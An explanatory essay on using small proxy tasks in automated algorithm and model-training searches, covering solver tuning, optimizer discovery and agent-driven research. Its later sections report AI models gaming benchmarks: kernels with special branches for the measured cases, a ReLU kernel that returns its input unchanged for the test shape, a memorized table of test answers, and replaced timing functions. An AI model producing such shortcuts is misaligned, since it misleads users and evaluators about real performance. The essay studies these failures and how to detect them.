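A search may score hundreds or even millions of candidates, so each test has to be quick, but the real task is often slow. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), training one 486-million-parameter language model, small by current standards, takes about 45 hours on a B200, a fast AI chip. Testing 700 changes that way would take one chip more than three and a half years.

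Searches therefore use a proxy task, a small task that takes little compute and stands in for the large one. For a solver, this usually means smaller or easier instances. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) gives examples from machine learning: using a model with 1 billion parameters instead of 90 billion, or briefly training an existing model further instead of training one from scratch.

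### What a proxy has to get right

Scores on the proxy don't have to be close to scores at full scale, but the proxy has to rank the candidates in the same order, at least near the top. In this invented example, a search tests three changes to a baseline:

| Candidate | Error on the proxy | Error at full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 12% |
| A | 24% | 13% |
| B | 27% | 10% |
| C | 29% | 9% |

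All the errors are much lower at full scale, which does no harm. But the search picks A, the only change that makes the full-scale system worse. If the search had also tried a hundred broken programs that fail at both scales, the small-scale and full-scale rankings would be almost perfectly correlated, and the search would still pick A. A high correlation across all candidates therefore doesn't guarantee that the search will pick a good one.

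Rankings can flip because a change may help less, or more, as the system grows. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, tends to fall towards a floor as a power of the model's size. Suppose the loss above the floor is N^(−0.30) for the baseline and 0.95 × N^(−0.28) for a new method, where N is the size relative to the proxy. On the proxy, where N = 1, the new method's loss above the floor is 5% lower. The curves cross at N = (1/0.95)^50, or about 13, and at 1,000 times the proxy's size the new method's loss above the floor is 9% higher. A test at a single size isn't enough to determine the exponents. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* makes the general point that proxy experiments alone can't establish whether a result holds at scale, so larger ones are needed.

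### Tuning a route planner on easy maps

Styles, Hoos and Müller (2012), in *Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, wanted to speed up LKH, a leading solver for the travelling salesman problem, on maps with several thousand cities. With its default settings, LKH can take several hours on such a map, and a single tuning run would have taken up to a year, so they tuned it on maps with 200 to 1,500 cities, which LKH could solve in less than a minute.

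Styles and colleagues ran the tuner ParamILS 300 times, for 24 hours each, and each run returned one setting. They compared the standard procedure, which keeps the setting that scores best on the tuning instances, with one that retests the settings on harder, intermediate instances and keeps the winner there. They also tried using the intermediate instances for both tuning and selection. The final test had 3,192 maps with up to 6,000 cities. The table shows the median speedup over LKH's default settings, by number of tuning runs. Figures below 1 are slowdowns.

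| Tuned on | Selected on | 10 runs | 25 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Easy | Intermediate | 1.29 | 1.52 | 1.71 |
| Intermediate | Intermediate | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The standard procedure made LKH slower on the large maps, and more tuning runs made it slower still. On the easy maps, the chosen setting's speedup rose from 2.78 with 10 runs to 4.09 with 50. Some settings were excellent on easy maps but poor on large ones, and with more runs the procedure was more likely to find and choose one of them.

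Easy maps were good enough for finding candidate settings but not for choosing among them. The best of the 300 settings sped up LKH by a factor of 3.19 on the large maps, but results on the easy maps didn't show which one it was. Tuning on the intermediate maps throughout was less successful, probably because each test took longer and the tuner could try fewer settings in 24 hours. Adding a selection step on the intermediate maps increased the computing time per tuning run from 1,459 to 2,640 minutes, but it was still worthwhile when total computing time was equal. With 100 days of computing, selecting on the intermediate maps gave a speedup of 1.71, while selecting on the easy maps gave 0.61, a slowdown.

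Size may not explain the whole difference. The standard procedure picks the winner on the same instances that the tuner used, while the better procedure uses fresh ones, so some of the benefit could come from avoiding ordinary overtuning. Styles and colleagues didn't try selecting on fresh easy maps, which would have separated the two effects. The intermediate maps were also more than a small step towards the target, since they took LKH about 6 to 10 minutes each. The test maps averaged about 4 minutes, although the hardest took more than 48.

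The easy instances worked better for the integer-programming solver CPLEX. With 50 runs, the standard procedure gave a speedup of 1.61, and selecting on intermediate instances increased it to 2.64. Fuego, a program that plays the board game Go, was allowed 10,000 simulated games in the easy version of the task and 300,000 in the target version. With 30 runs, selecting on the easy version gave settings that won 0.94 times as often as the default when playing black and 1.25 times as often when playing white. Selecting with 100,000 simulated games increased these figures to 1.17 and 1.41.

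Smaller tuning instances sometimes produce better algorithms than larger ones. *Can We Use Small/Easy Problems to Tune Algorithms for Large/Difficult Problems?* (2019) tuned algorithms on travelling salesman maps of various sizes, then tested every tuned algorithm on every size. For several sizes, the best algorithm was one tuned on smaller maps. *Training Sets for Algorithm Tuning* (Alkhalifa and Corne, 2021) kept the number of cities fixed and varied their layout. Tuning on the target layout tended to work best when the maps were hard enough, but for easier layouts, tuning on a different one sometimes produced a better algorithm. This might be because a tuner has little basis for ranking settings when all of them solve an instance easily.

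### From small images to large ones

Some early successes of this approach in machine learning came from searches for neural network designs. Zoph and colleagues (2018) used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, as a proxy for ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 categories. They searched for a small block of layers on CIFAR-10, then stacked more copies of it to build a larger network, NASNet, for ImageNet. NASNet classified 82.7% of the ImageNet test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best human-designed network at the time. It also performed well on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set. However, people decided how to stack the blocks, so the search did not cover the design of the whole network.

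*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) left much less of the design to people. Its search started from empty programs and assembled entire learning algorithms from 65 basic mathematical operations. The tests had to be extremely fast, because even for simple linear problems only about one random program in ten million was acceptable. Each proxy task was to tell apart two CIFAR-10 categories, with each image compressed from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. A processor core could test thousands of programs per second.

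Real and colleagues ran the search 20 times on 36 pairs of categories and tested the 20 winners on the nine remaining pairs. Thirteen beat a two-layer neural network, the hand-designed reference. They then took the best winner to full-size images, including images from three other collections:

| Images | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved algorithm | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
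| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% | 10% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% | 20% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% | 11% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% | 22% |

The last column compares the evolved algorithm with the two-layer network. The evolved algorithm's advantage carried over to inputs at least 12 times as large and to new kinds of image. The baselines were weak by the standards of 2020, because the search space didn't include the convolutional layers that good image models used. But Real and colleagues compared them carefully, tuning each baseline with as much computing as they had spent on finding and tuning the evolved algorithm.

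The algorithm's constants needed retuning at full size, much like the thresholds of the bin-packing rules. Retuning wasn't always enough, because some evolved programs used a formula in place of a constant. For example, a program might set its learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, to the product of two other quantities that happened to give a good value on the proxy. Real and colleagues had to find such lines by hand and replace them with tunable constants.

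A proxy's small size can also affect which techniques a search finds. When Real and colleagues gave the algorithms 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches added random noise inside the network, a known way to prevent overfitting, compared with none of 30 when there were 800 examples. When training was short, all 30 searches made the learning rate shrink over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was ten times longer. Both techniques make sense under those conditions, but a proxy is usually short of data and training time, so a search may favour techniques that compensate for shortages the full-scale task doesn't have.

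This problem arose with data augmentation, which means training image models on altered copies of their images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. AutoAugment, a 2018 system from Google, searched for good combinations of alterations by training small networks on reduced datasets. Cubuk and colleagues (2019), who had also developed AutoAugment, argued that this method couldn't find the right strength of alteration. In their experiments, stronger alterations worked best for larger networks and for larger training sets, so a strength chosen on a small network and dataset would be too weak for the real task.

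RandAugment, proposed as a replacement for AutoAugment, picks alterations at random. It has only two settings, the number of alterations applied to each image and their strength, so people can tune it directly on the full task. On ImageNet, one large network reached 85.0% accuracy with RandAugment tuned this way and 84.4% with AutoAugment, a more elaborate method found by searching on a smaller proxy task.

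### Optimizers that train neural networks

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. At each step, it uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, scales each weight's update based on the recent size of its gradients.

In 2023 Chen and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search to find an optimizer called Lion. It averages recent gradients and uses only the sign of each entry, so apart from a term that shrinks the weights, every weight moves up or down by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than AdamW. The search tested candidates on small proxy tasks, which typically took less than 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger.

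Chen and colleagues knew that programs could win on the proxy and fail at scale, so they tested the candidates on progressively larger tasks. Programs that did well on the proxy moved to a task about ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there moved to one about a hundred times larger than the proxy. This is the same idea as selecting LKH's settings on intermediate maps. Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the computing needed to train some image models by up to a factor of five, and that it did about as well as AdamW-type optimizers or better on language models.

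In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues retested Lion and nine other alternatives to AdamW on language models. They suspected that many reported gains came from badly tuned baselines. In one widely copied training recipe, adjusting only AdamW's learning rate made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, matching the speedup claimed for several new optimizers.

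They therefore tuned all the optimizers the same way. Starting from published settings, they varied one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. Using the same values for every optimizer would have been unfair. For example, the best weight decay, which controls how strongly the weights shrink, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

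They measure speedup as D_AdamW / D_new, where D_new is the amount of training text the new optimizer used and D_AdamW is the amount AdamW would need to reach the same loss. On models with up to 520 million parameters, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size. The funnel had produced an optimizer that worked at scale, but on language models it lost its speed advantage when AdamW was well tuned, though it still uses less memory.

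The fastest optimizers in the comparison were human designs such as Muon and SOAP, which treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every weight separately. Their advantage also shrank as models grew, with the best speedup falling from 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.3 at 300 to 520 million and 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, Muon's models no longer did better than AdamW's on a set of standard tests, averaging 66.98% against 67.15%. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

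Like model size, the amount of training text changed the ranking of the optimizers. Muon was best with one to four times a standard amount of about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. At eight times that amount, SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, did better. The ranking could also change within a training run, because the loss curves sometimes crossed as the learning rate fell towards the end. A search that stops each run early to save time could therefore pick the wrong optimizer, even with a full-sized model.

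*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes that the speedup has to shrink. In its experiments, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Maintaining that speedup required particular rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay as the model grows. With a simpler rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times.

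Tuning could therefore explain much of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues used formulas fitted to smaller models to set the optimizers' learning rates for models with 1.2 billion parameters, and checked the result with a full round of tuning only for AdamW. If the formulas were less accurate for Muon than for AdamW, the comparison understated Muon's speedup. The other study checked all four optimizers on its larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and none of these changes helped.

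Much larger experiments also contradict the prediction that Muon would lose its lead. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens at the chip company NVIDIA. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW, as they had on small models. But Khona and colleagues first had to modify SOAP, because the small-model version became unstable when each update used a very large batch of text.

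A proxy can also fail because of its batch size, even when its model size is right. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), two optimizers that adjust each weight separately, AdEMAMix and Mars, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because the study's most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches, at most 0.1 million tokens compared with at least 0.4 million in their own. Averaging past gradients, as those two optimizers do, helps more when small batches make the gradients noisy.

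Another approach is to make the optimizer a neural network and train it on many tasks. Metz and colleagues (2022) trained the best-known example, VeLO, using about as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) do in a month. VeLO was supposed to need no tuning, but they found that it did poorly on models much larger, and training runs much longer, than those it had learned from. Rezk and colleagues (2023) then tested VeLO on an independent set of training tasks. They found that it had a setting that needed tuning for each problem, and that it was no faster than conventional optimizers.

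### Why small models are hard to compare

Another disadvantage of using small models as proxies is that their results depend more on tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, using randomly chosen settings. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million.

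Suppose a search tries four random settings for each new idea. By these figures, it has a 28% chance of finding at least one good setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A search on the smaller model would therefore often reject a good idea, or choose a worse one, because of unlucky settings. It would need to try 16 settings per idea to reach 73%.

Lourie and colleagues also tested whether small models can predict the loss of larger ones. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and compared its predictions with the losses of models with up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They conclude that poor tuning causes many of the failures blamed on small models. They caution against extrapolating exact losses, because small errors compound,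 and recommend using small models to learn how a design behaves as it grows.

One case study used this approach to decide where to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The small-scale experiments showed that placing these layers before the main computations works better as models grow, a conclusion researchers had taken years to reach. This is good evidence that careful small experiments can recover a known result, but weaker evidence that they can answer open questions.

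Testing each candidate at 256 settings takes too much compute for most automated searches. A search with 700 candidates would need about 179,000 training runs at each model size. A person comparing two designs can manage it, since the smallest models train in less than an hour on one chip.

### AI agents and a small language model

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, let an AI agent improve the training program of a small language model, using a system he called autoresearch. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

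The experiment used *nanochat*, Karpathy's program for training small language models. The user chooses only the number of layers, and the program derives the width, learning rate and other settings from that. The proxy had 12 layers and took about five minutes to train on eight chips. The larger model had 24 layers, which were also wider, so it had roughly eight times as many parameters in its layers.

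Karpathy keeps a public record of how long *nanochat* must train to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the agent's changes cut this time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Most of the reduction came from training on less text, about 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 9.5.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The old program's CORE score averaged 0.257 over seven runs, ranging from 0.251 to 0.268, while the new program's averaged 0.269 over five. If both programs vary equally, the difference is about four times its standard error. The new program also reached a slightly lower loss on held-out text, despite its shorter training.

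It is less clear how much each change contributed, because the record includes only their combined effect on the larger model. A few changes could account for the whole gain, while others have no effect or make the model worse. Much of the gain might also come from hyperparameter tuning. Karpathy acknowledged that the agent mostly does something like this unless it gets more specific instructions. In a second round, he told it to look for ideas in a similar project, and it added new components to the network as well. He reported that this round cut the time further, to 1.65 hours.

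An earlier entry in the same record shows how a setting can fail to transfer. Karpathy had chosen a batch size of about 0.5 million tokens using the 12-layer model. A 26-layer model trained better with 1 million, and doubling the batch size helped reduce the training time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. He then added a formula to calculate the batch size from the number of layers. Such formulas may partly explain why the agent's changes transferred so easily, since the program already adjusts the settings most likely to go wrong at a new size. *nanochat* also requires that any change work for every number of layers.

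There is stronger independent evidence that the search works than that its results carry over to larger models. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had several agents improve the 12-layer *nanochat* model within a fixed training time. In 200 trials, the agents raised its CORE score from 0.162 to 0.224, a gain of 39%. But the search was optimizing that score, and the gain was measured on the same size of model.

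Some of their gain may also be specific to the hardware. One agent replaced the program's slow method for attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another, with a faster one. The agents then used the saved time to train on more text. The starting program ran on Ning and colleagues' own chips and setup, so a larger model would benefit only to the extent that it had the same bottleneck.

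Karpathy expects leading AI companies to adopt the method by having many agents tune small models, then trying the best ideas on larger and larger ones. The same process helped with LKH and Lion, and Karpathy's result covers one step, from 12 layers to 24. Success at the later steps is less certain, and an alignment method found by other AI agents failed to carry over to a production model. Retesting the 20 changes one at a time at 24 layers, with the old program tuned equally well, would show how many of them the 12-layer tests had ranked correctly.

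## Programs that recognize the benchmark

A search can also produce a program that checks which case it is running on, handles the measured cases specially and neglects the others. Such a feature is a benchmark fingerprint. Gallego found many fingerprints in the winning programs from the ten-step searches mentioned earlier and from similar searches.

### The loop and the held-out test

The programs were GPU kernels, which are short programs that carry out one calculation on a graphics processor. Twelve tasks came from cryptography and ten from scientific computing. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) describes the scientific computing tasks in more detail. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on the tasks separately, and 65 searches finished. Each task had a working starting kernel, three measured configurations and one held-out configuration. A configuration might be an input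 size or a set of cryptographic parameters.

In each round, the language model received the task description, its last attempt, the best kernel so far and the results of both, and wrote a new kernel. The harness, the fixed program around the model, ran that kernel on the three measured configurations. For each one it checked the output and calculated f, the kernel's speed as a fraction of the hardware's limit. The score was

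S = (f₁ · f₂ · f₃)^(1/3),

or 0 if any output was wrong. The new kernel replaced the best one only if its score was strictly higher.

After the last round, usually the tenth to fifteenth, the harness ran the starting and final kernels on the held-out configuration, whose results it never gave the model. Gallego counted a search as a win if the final score was at least 1.05 times the starting score. The win transferred if the final kernel was also at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the held-out configuration and gave correct output.

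Of 53 wins, 16 (30%) failed to transfer. Even if the wins were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would be about 20% to 44%. Nobody had told the models to game the benchmark, and the task descriptions required kernels that work for any parameter values.

### How the wins failed

The table gives one example of each cause. Speeds are relative to the starting kernel.

| Cause | Failed wins | Example | Measured cases | Held-out case |
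|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the measured case is fast | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code on a branch the search never ran | 2 | LogUp, Gemini | 36.5 | wrong output |
| Strategy suits the measured data's statistics | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Hardware leaves no room for a gain | 2 | Goldilocks NTT, Gemini | 1.40 | 1.01 |

The sumcheck kernel multiplies d tables of numbers as part of a cryptographic proof. In all three measured configurations, d was 2. Opus wrote a fast branch for that value, which it called "the benchmark case" in its notes, and left slower general code for other values. The held-out configuration had d = 3, so it used the slower code. GPT-5.5 did something similar with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. It wrote fast routines for sizes 32, 64 and 128 and a crude method for every other size. Its kernel was 2.95 times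 as fast as the starting kernel on the measured sizes, but only 0.23 times as fast at size 256, where the crude method needs about 32 times as much arithmetic as the starting kernel.

One of the nine kernels in this group has no such branch. Opus rewrote a multiplication routine to use a small table. The measured configurations use the routine three times per thread, but the held-out one uses it 15 times, which exhausts the processor's fast storage. The kernel runs at 2.10 times the starting speed on the measured configurations and 0.34 times on the held-out one. Opus never mentions the held-out configuration in its notes, so "recognize" describes this case only loosely.

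LogUp, a method for proving that values come from a table, has to work in two number systems, and the measured configurations used only one. Gemini wrote code for both, but a constant in the code for the unmeasured system was off by 5 in about 9 billion. The search never ran that code, so it could not penalize the error. GPT-5.5 got the constant right, and its kernel was 46 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured cases and 27 times as fast on the held-out case.

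The bucket kernel sorts points into buckets and adds up each bucket. In the measured data the points are spread evenly, and Gemini's kernel assigned a single processing lane to each bucket. In the held-out data about 38% of the points fall into one bucket, so the other lanes wait for the lane processing that bucket.

The two failures in the last row are harmless. The Goldilocks kernel, for example, is faster at small sizes, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, but at the held-out size, memory speed limits the starting and final kernels equally. Excluding these two failures, 14 of the 53 wins (26%) failed because of the program itself.

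Most failures were also mild. Twelve of the 16 kernels lost their speedup but still ran at between 0.88 and 1.02 times the starting speed. The other four gave wrong output or ran at about a third of the starting speed or less.

Some of the mild failures may be timing noise. On a heat-flow task in *Metal-Sci*, Opus and GPT-5.5 never improved on the starting kernel, so their final kernels were identical to it. Their held-out speeds relative to that kernel should have been exactly 1, but were measured at 0.86 and 0.82. Noise that large could explain why the smallest wins failed, such as two gains of 9% and 13% on a magnetism simulation. The cryptographic results are more reliable, since the scores of three compute-heavy kernels varied by less than 1% when Gallego repeated the measurements.

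Identifying the causes also took some judgment. A language model assigned them, and a second model that hadn't seen the first one's grades agreed with it on 15 of 21 kernels.

### When the task text names the held-out case

The descriptions of three cryptographic tasks mistakenly disclosed the held-out configuration, and four winning kernels contained a branch written for it. On one hashing task, Gemini's kernel checked for the exact parameters of the disclosed variant. It ran 10.4 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured cases and 15.7 times as fast on the held-out one. The 30% figure counts these four kernels as transfers. If they are not counted as transfers, 33 of the 53 wins (62%) transferred.

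To test the effect of the disclosure, Gallego ran nine new searches with the original descriptions, one for each combination of three tasks and three models, and nine more with the held-out configuration removed. With the disclosure, four of the nine final kernels had a branch for the held-out case. Without it, none of those four combinations produced such a branch. A new one appeared in GPT-5.5's kernel for a digital-signature task, because the held-out width of 32 bytes is a public standard that the model could guess. That kernel handled every width well and transferred.

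The pass rate was seven of nine with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. Gallego stresses one result, for GPT-5.5 on a task called Kyber, where the held-out speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68 without the disclosure. But on the same task, Opus went from wrong output to 2.29 and Gemini from 0.54 to 2.17. Each condition had only one search, so all three changes could be chance. The test is good evidence that models write code for a case they have read about, but much weaker evidence that this inflated the results.

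### How recognizing instances inflates a score

Gallego also proves that a search can inflate its score even if it learns only which of two programs scored higher. Suppose all instances fall into m equally common groups, and a program can be made better or worse by σ on any group it recognizes. The benchmark contains N randomly drawn instances, so some groups are overrepresented by chance.

The search arranges the groups in pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that is σ better on the first group and σ worse on the second, and compares its score with that of a neutral program. This shows which group has more instances in the benchmark. After m/2 comparisons, the search builds a final program that is σ better on the more common group in every pair and σ worse on the other.

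Over all possible instances, these gains and losses cancel, so the final program is exactly as good as the neutral one. On the benchmark, its score is higher by

(σ/N) · Σ |n − n′|,

where n and n′ are the numbers of benchmark instances in the two groups of a pair. On average this is at least (σ/8)√(m/N). With 48 instances, 12 groups and σ equal to half the score range, six comparisons raised the score by about 14 points out of 100 in simulations.

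The kernels needed only a simple branch, because their three measured configurations never changed and each kernel received the configuration's parameters as inputs. The proof shows that such inflation is possible with very little feedback, but it doesn't predict how often it will happen.

A companion result shows when this kind of cheating fails. If no single configuration has a probability above μ, and a program can name at most L of them, the average inflation is at most 2σL√(μ/N). A few branches can cover a cryptographic modulus, which comes from a short list of standards, but an input size drawn from 100,000 possibilities is almost impossible to guess. The result doesn't cover programs that test for a range of sizes, or strategies like the bucket kernel's that suit the data's statistics.

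### The wins that transferred

The held-out configurations often changed the mathematics as well as the size, so many of the successful kernels passed demanding tests. Opus made a kernel for elliptic-curve sums 2.70 times as fast on one curve, and the speedup on another curve was 2.71 times. The kernel read the curve's parameters from its inputs and used the same code for any curve. On a plasma-physics task, all three models' gains carried over almost completely or grew.

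The programs that passed kept very different shares of their gains. Apart from the disclosed cases, 19 cryptographic wins transferred. Thirteen of them kept at least half of their gain, and nine of those kept all of it or more. Opus's bucket kernel passed even though it kept only 2% of its gain, falling from 8.36 times the starting speed to 1.18 times. Gemini's kernel for the same task had nearly the same weakness and failed.

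### When specializing is legitimate

A branch for a particular case can be legitimate. On one hashing task, Opus wrote separate code for all three sizes in the task description and tuned each equally, and its kernel passed. Programmers also routinely specialize GPU kernels, because a neural network uses the same few array shapes repeatedly. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel with a loop fixed at 64 channels. Because the compiler knows that number in advance, it can keep the intermediate values in fast storage, and the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as the standard library, PyTorch.

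They contrast this with a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so ReLU left them unchanged. The kernel simply returned any array that had the exact shape used in the test, and it scored a 374-fold speedup. A specialized loop is correct for every array of the right shape, but this shortcut is wrong whenever such an array contains a negative number.

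GPT-5.5 wrote the ReLU kernel without feedback, from a prompt that included the code for generating the test inputs. Having that code in the prompt can therefore be enough to produce a fingerprint. Gallego attributes the fingerprints to selection pressure, but did not compare them with kernels written from the same information without search, so it is unclear how much the search loop contributed.

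As with packing rules, poor results on other cases matter only to users who will encounter those cases. But Gallego's tasks explicitly required general kernels, so kernels that neglected other cases did not meet the requirements. *CAKE* (2026), a system for writing kernels, first tunes kernels for single shapes. In a separate stage, it combines them, with explicit conditions for using each one and a fallback for all other shapes. It tests the combination on held-out inputs before reporting a speedup.

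### Other audits of AI-written kernels

*KernelBench-Verified* tested kernels by seven models on 250 problems. Besides the usual inputs between 0 and 1, it used inputs that were three times as large, a hundredth as large, or negative. On 35 problems (14%), at least one model's kernel passed the usual test and failed a new one. Some of these kernels were shortcuts, while others were genuine attempts with rounding errors that grew on larger or smaller numbers. The average speedup of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, mostly because Zhang and colleagues also switched on a standard acceleration feature in the PyTorch baseline.

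A kernel can also be correct on every input and still fail in the system it was meant for. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five agents rewrite kernels from 11 AI models. They then put the winning kernels back into those models. Four of the agents had made isolated kernels 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast on average. Only 22 of the 110 sets of winning kernels ran correctly in the models without changes. After they removed the faulty kernels, the models ran at most 1.25 times as fast on average.

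Part of that drop occurs because each kernel accounts for only part of a model's running time. If a kernel takes up a fifth of that time and becomes three times as fast, the whole model speeds up by only 15%. The failures are better evidence of poor transfer. Most of those with a known cause came from conflicts with the compiler or from array shapes that the isolated tests had not used. Kernels also interfered with one another. Of 71 winning kernels that covered a whole layer of a model, 26 gave wrong results when the same agent's smaller kernels ran inside them.

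A kernel's speedup also depends on the hardware. According to *KernelBenchX* (2026), the typical correct kernel's speedup was 2.15 times as large on its best GPU as on its worst. The share of correct kernels that were slower than PyTorch was 18% on one type of GPU and 76% on another.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in larger programs. They gave coding agents visible tests of single features, such as individual database commands, and kept hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Instead of a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although ordinary bugs can also make a program fail a combined test. Longer searches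 didn't reliably close the gap.

These rates shouldn't be combined with counts of direct cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 14.5% of submitted kernels for offences such as replacing the timing function or computing at lower precision than the task required. The measured speed of such a kernel can be false even on the benchmark's own cases.

### Designing a held-out test

Gallego first advises keeping the held-out case out of the task text and choosing one that a model can't guess. A model can guess a hidden value if the possible values form a short public list. On a sampling task in *Metal-Sci*, the measured dimensions were 8, 16 and 32, and the held-out one was 24. GPT-5.5 wrote a special branch for 24 without being told the value, and passed. Two of the fingerprints were discovered only because the held-out grid sizes, 192 and 1536, aren't powers of two. Changes to the data's distribution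 are even harder for a model to anticipate.

The held-out test should measure speed as well as correctness, since all nine kernels in the largest group gave correct output. It should also include new values in arrays of the original shape, because only those expose the ReLU shortcut. The shortcut would pass a test with new array shapes, since the kernel runs ordinary, correct code for those.

Searching the code for branches that test configuration values is an easy first check, but it would miss the multiplication routine and the wrong constant. Gallego also argues that rules in the prompt don't help. The sumcheck description forbade fixing parameters in the code in advance, and Opus's kernel met this rule by reading d from its inputs and then branching on it. But that is one narrow rule, and Gallego didn't compare searches with and without it. Removing information from the prompt may work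 better. When *KernelBench-Verified* left out the test inputs and configuration, the models stopped producing the four remaining shortcuts that its audit of 453 fast kernels had confirmed.

Gallego recommends reporting the cause of each failure along with the rate, because the 30% failure rate includes two harmless cases and leaves out the four kernels written for a disclosed case. The rate is also based on one chip, one search per model and task, and one held-out configuration per task. When Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches, the sumcheck kernel had a different fingerprint but almost the same held-out speed, 0.89. The signature kernel transferred again, and the repeat of the search that had produced the multiplication routine found no improvement.

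Testing on more held-out configurations would distinguish a kernel that is slow everywhere else from one that happens to be slow at a single size, but it would still miss some errors. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels written by 28 models on hidden instances, then had another AI agent try other permitted inputs on the kernels that passed. The agent found disqualifying bugs in 28 of those kernels.

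## Searching on many tasks instead of one

A held-out test can reveal that an algorithm fails elsewhere, but only after the search is over. With a broader benchmark, the search can reject such algorithms along the way. Suppose the benchmark for the amended packing rule had contained a stream of four 4s as well as the list 4, 4, 6, 6. The amended rule would have needed six bins in total and Best Fit five, so the search would have kept Best Fit, even though it needs one more bin than the amended rule on the mixed list. Keeping both rules and using the better one for each list would take only four bins in total.

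### More training tasks

Goldie and colleagues built DiscoGen, a program that generates tasks for AI agents that develop machine-learning algorithms. Each task specifies a field, such as image classification, and the parts of the training program that the agent may rewrite. It also specifies separate datasets for the agent's experiments and the final test. DiscoGen creates the test code only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't adapt to it.

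For a field with m rewritable parts and d datasets, the number of tasks is proportional to

(2^m − 1)(3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1).

Each task leaves each part either open or fixed, and uses each dataset for experiments, for testing or for neither. These choices give about 99 billion tasks across 14 fields, but 98% come from one field, training several agents at once, which has 17 datasets. All the fields together have fewer than 100 datasets, so the tasks are much less varied than their number suggests.

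DiscoBench is a fixed selection of these tasks. Goldie and colleagues had three language models, acting as agents, write algorithms for it from empty files, and compared the results with standard implementations. They report Elo ratings, which depend on how often one competitor beats another.

| | Datasets used in the search | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard implementations | 1129 | 1144 |
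| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

By the usual Elo formula, DeepSeek's algorithms would beat the standard ones in about 36% of comparisons on the search datasets and 30% on the held-out ones. That drop is small, and GPT-OSS's algorithms did better on the held-out datasets. Like ranks, Elo ratings don't show how far performance fell. No agent matched the standard implementations even on the search datasets, so the agents had no overall advantage to lose. Between 34% and 48% of their attempts produced no valid solution, often because the code assumed the array shapes of the datasets the agent had worked with.

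A second experiment varied the number of tasks used in the search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the DeepSeek agent's instructions 30 times, using 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks and aiming to improve the agent's results on held-out datasets. Goldie and colleagues then tested the final instructions on DiscoBench, including fields excluded from the tuning.

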